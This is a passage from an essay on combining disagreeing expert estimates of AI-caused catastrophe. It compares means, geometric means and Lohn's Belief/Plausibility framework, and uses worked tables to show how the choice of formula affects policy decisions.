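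Karger and colleagues put more emphasis on incentives. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them. In the tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This pattern fits the explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only after several decades. Incentives were no stronger in the later collaboration, which paid participants by the hour.

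The way participants were selected explains the size of the gap better than its persistence. The collaboration's organisers deliberately recruited people from opposite ends of the debate, so the 250-to-1 ratio doesn't describe experts in general. The tournament didn't select people this way, and its groups' median estimates for extinction differed by a factor of only about eight, but those groups didn't converge either.

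Lasting disagreement isn't unusual, even when researchers can run experiments to test their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The AI groups had no experiment to run, and most of their cruxes will not resolve until 2030.

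On the institute's newer LEAP panel, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do on some questions, so their disagreement about extinction may have little to do with how quickly each group thinks AI will improve.

### What an average does to two camps

Suppose 11 members of a panel answer 0.1% and 11 answer 25%, roughly the two groups' medians at the start of the collaboration. The mean and the median are both 12.55%, and the geometric mean (the square root of 0.001 × 0.25) is 1.6%, but nobody on the panel gave either answer. One extra member on either side would move the median to that side's answer.

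The mean and the geometric mean also respond very differently to the sceptics' exact answer.

| Sceptics' estimate (concerned group stays at 25%) | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001% | 12.5% | 0.05% |

The mean is about half the concerned group's figure whether the sceptics write one in a thousand or one in a million. The geometric mean depends heavily on which of the two they write, and few people can tell such small chances apart.

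A decision maker who thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right should use the mean. Analysts often prefer the geometric mean of the odds, here 1.8%, because it gives the same result whether they combine the answers before or after accounting for new evidence. If a discovery triples everyone's odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds triple too. With the plain mean, combining the answers before accounting for the discovery gives 30%, while combining them afterwards gives 25%.

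### One number or every answer

A regulator eventually has to act, and a cost-benefit calculation needs a single probability. If organisers publish only a spread from 0.1% to 25%, officials can pick whichever end supports what they already wanted to do. Organisers can prevent this by fixing in advance a formula for combining the estimates.

Publishing every expert's distribution, as Morgan and Keith did for climate sensitivity, lets readers see that there are two camps. A camp's size is a poor guide to how likely it is to be right. In the AI collaboration, for example, the split was even because the organisers chose 11 people for each side. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* cites work that warns against simply merging the beliefs of disagreeing experts, because the result may look too precise. That work favours keeping a set of probabilities instead.

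The SSHAC earthquake studies are meant to represent the whole range of defensible views in one distribution. This works when the result is a hazard curve with visible width, but less well for a single event such as extinction, because averaging estimates of 0.1% and 25% gives one number that doesn't show how far apart they were.

A decision often doesn't require a combined figure. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding that catastrophe at $100 trillion.

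| Probability of catastrophe | Value of the measure | Worth $1 billion? | Worth $500 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (sceptics) | $10 billion | Yes | No |
| 1.6% (geometric mean) | $160 billion | Yes | No |
| 12.55% (mean) | $1.3 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 25% (concerned group) | $2.5 trillion | Yes | Yes |

Both camps support the cheaper measure, so officials can adopt it without deciding who is right. One sceptic in the collaboration similarly argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. Whether to adopt the expensive measure depends on which averaging formula is used, and readers could not see this in a report that gave only one average.

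When experts still disagree, organisers should publish all the individual answers and work out which decision each camp's answers support. They need a single number only if those decisions differ. In that case, they should combine the answers using a formula they announced before seeing them, and show what the other common formulas would have given.

### Doing without a single probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that probability is the wrong way to describe AI risk. Probability works well for randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up, but badly for ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the sides.

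Lohn imagines a die with one side that has a star, two that are blank and three that nobody has seen. One side in six is known to have a star, and he calls this fraction the Belief that a roll will show one. The Plausibility of a star is four in six, because only the two blank sides are evidence against it. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. Someone who goes by the three visible sides would give a probability of one in three.

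For AI, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). The implied probability of catastrophe is C / (C + N), so experts with very different levels of ignorance can arrive at the same figure.

| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who claims to know everything relevant | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
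| Expert who admits to knowing very little | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |
| Possible sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Possible concerned expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

The last two rows show that the camps might agree about how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, so this is only a possibility. Lohn thinks, from their written reasons, that the two groups' Beliefs probably did differ. He reports that the researchers behind the collaboration have since called for more weight on alternative frameworks, including this one.

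Combining the experts is harder than describing them. Lohn presents several rules, and they give very different results for camps at 0.1% and 25% that both claim no ignorance:

- Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.03%, lower than even the sceptics' figure, because it treats each camp as a separate source of evidence that no catastrophe will occur.
- Yager's rule turns the conflict between the camps into ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.025% and a Plausibility of 25%.
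- Logarithmic pooling gives 1.8%, the same as the geometric mean of the odds.

Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling when experts have read the same material, as these two groups largely had. In that case the new method leads back to an ordinary average. He concedes that the rules can produce strange and conflicting results, and that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have less practice with them.

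Scoring is a more serious problem. Organisers can check forecasts of 25% by seeing whether about a quarter of them come true, but an expert who claims 99.6% ignorance has said almost nothing that events could contradict. A government given a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7% for a catastrophe also has to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

His practical suggestion is more useful than the mathematics. He wants officials to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The extra questions take little effort, and an organiser can publish the answers next to each expert's probability without combining them. If two experts both say 25%, a reader could then see which of them has evidence and which is mostly guessing.
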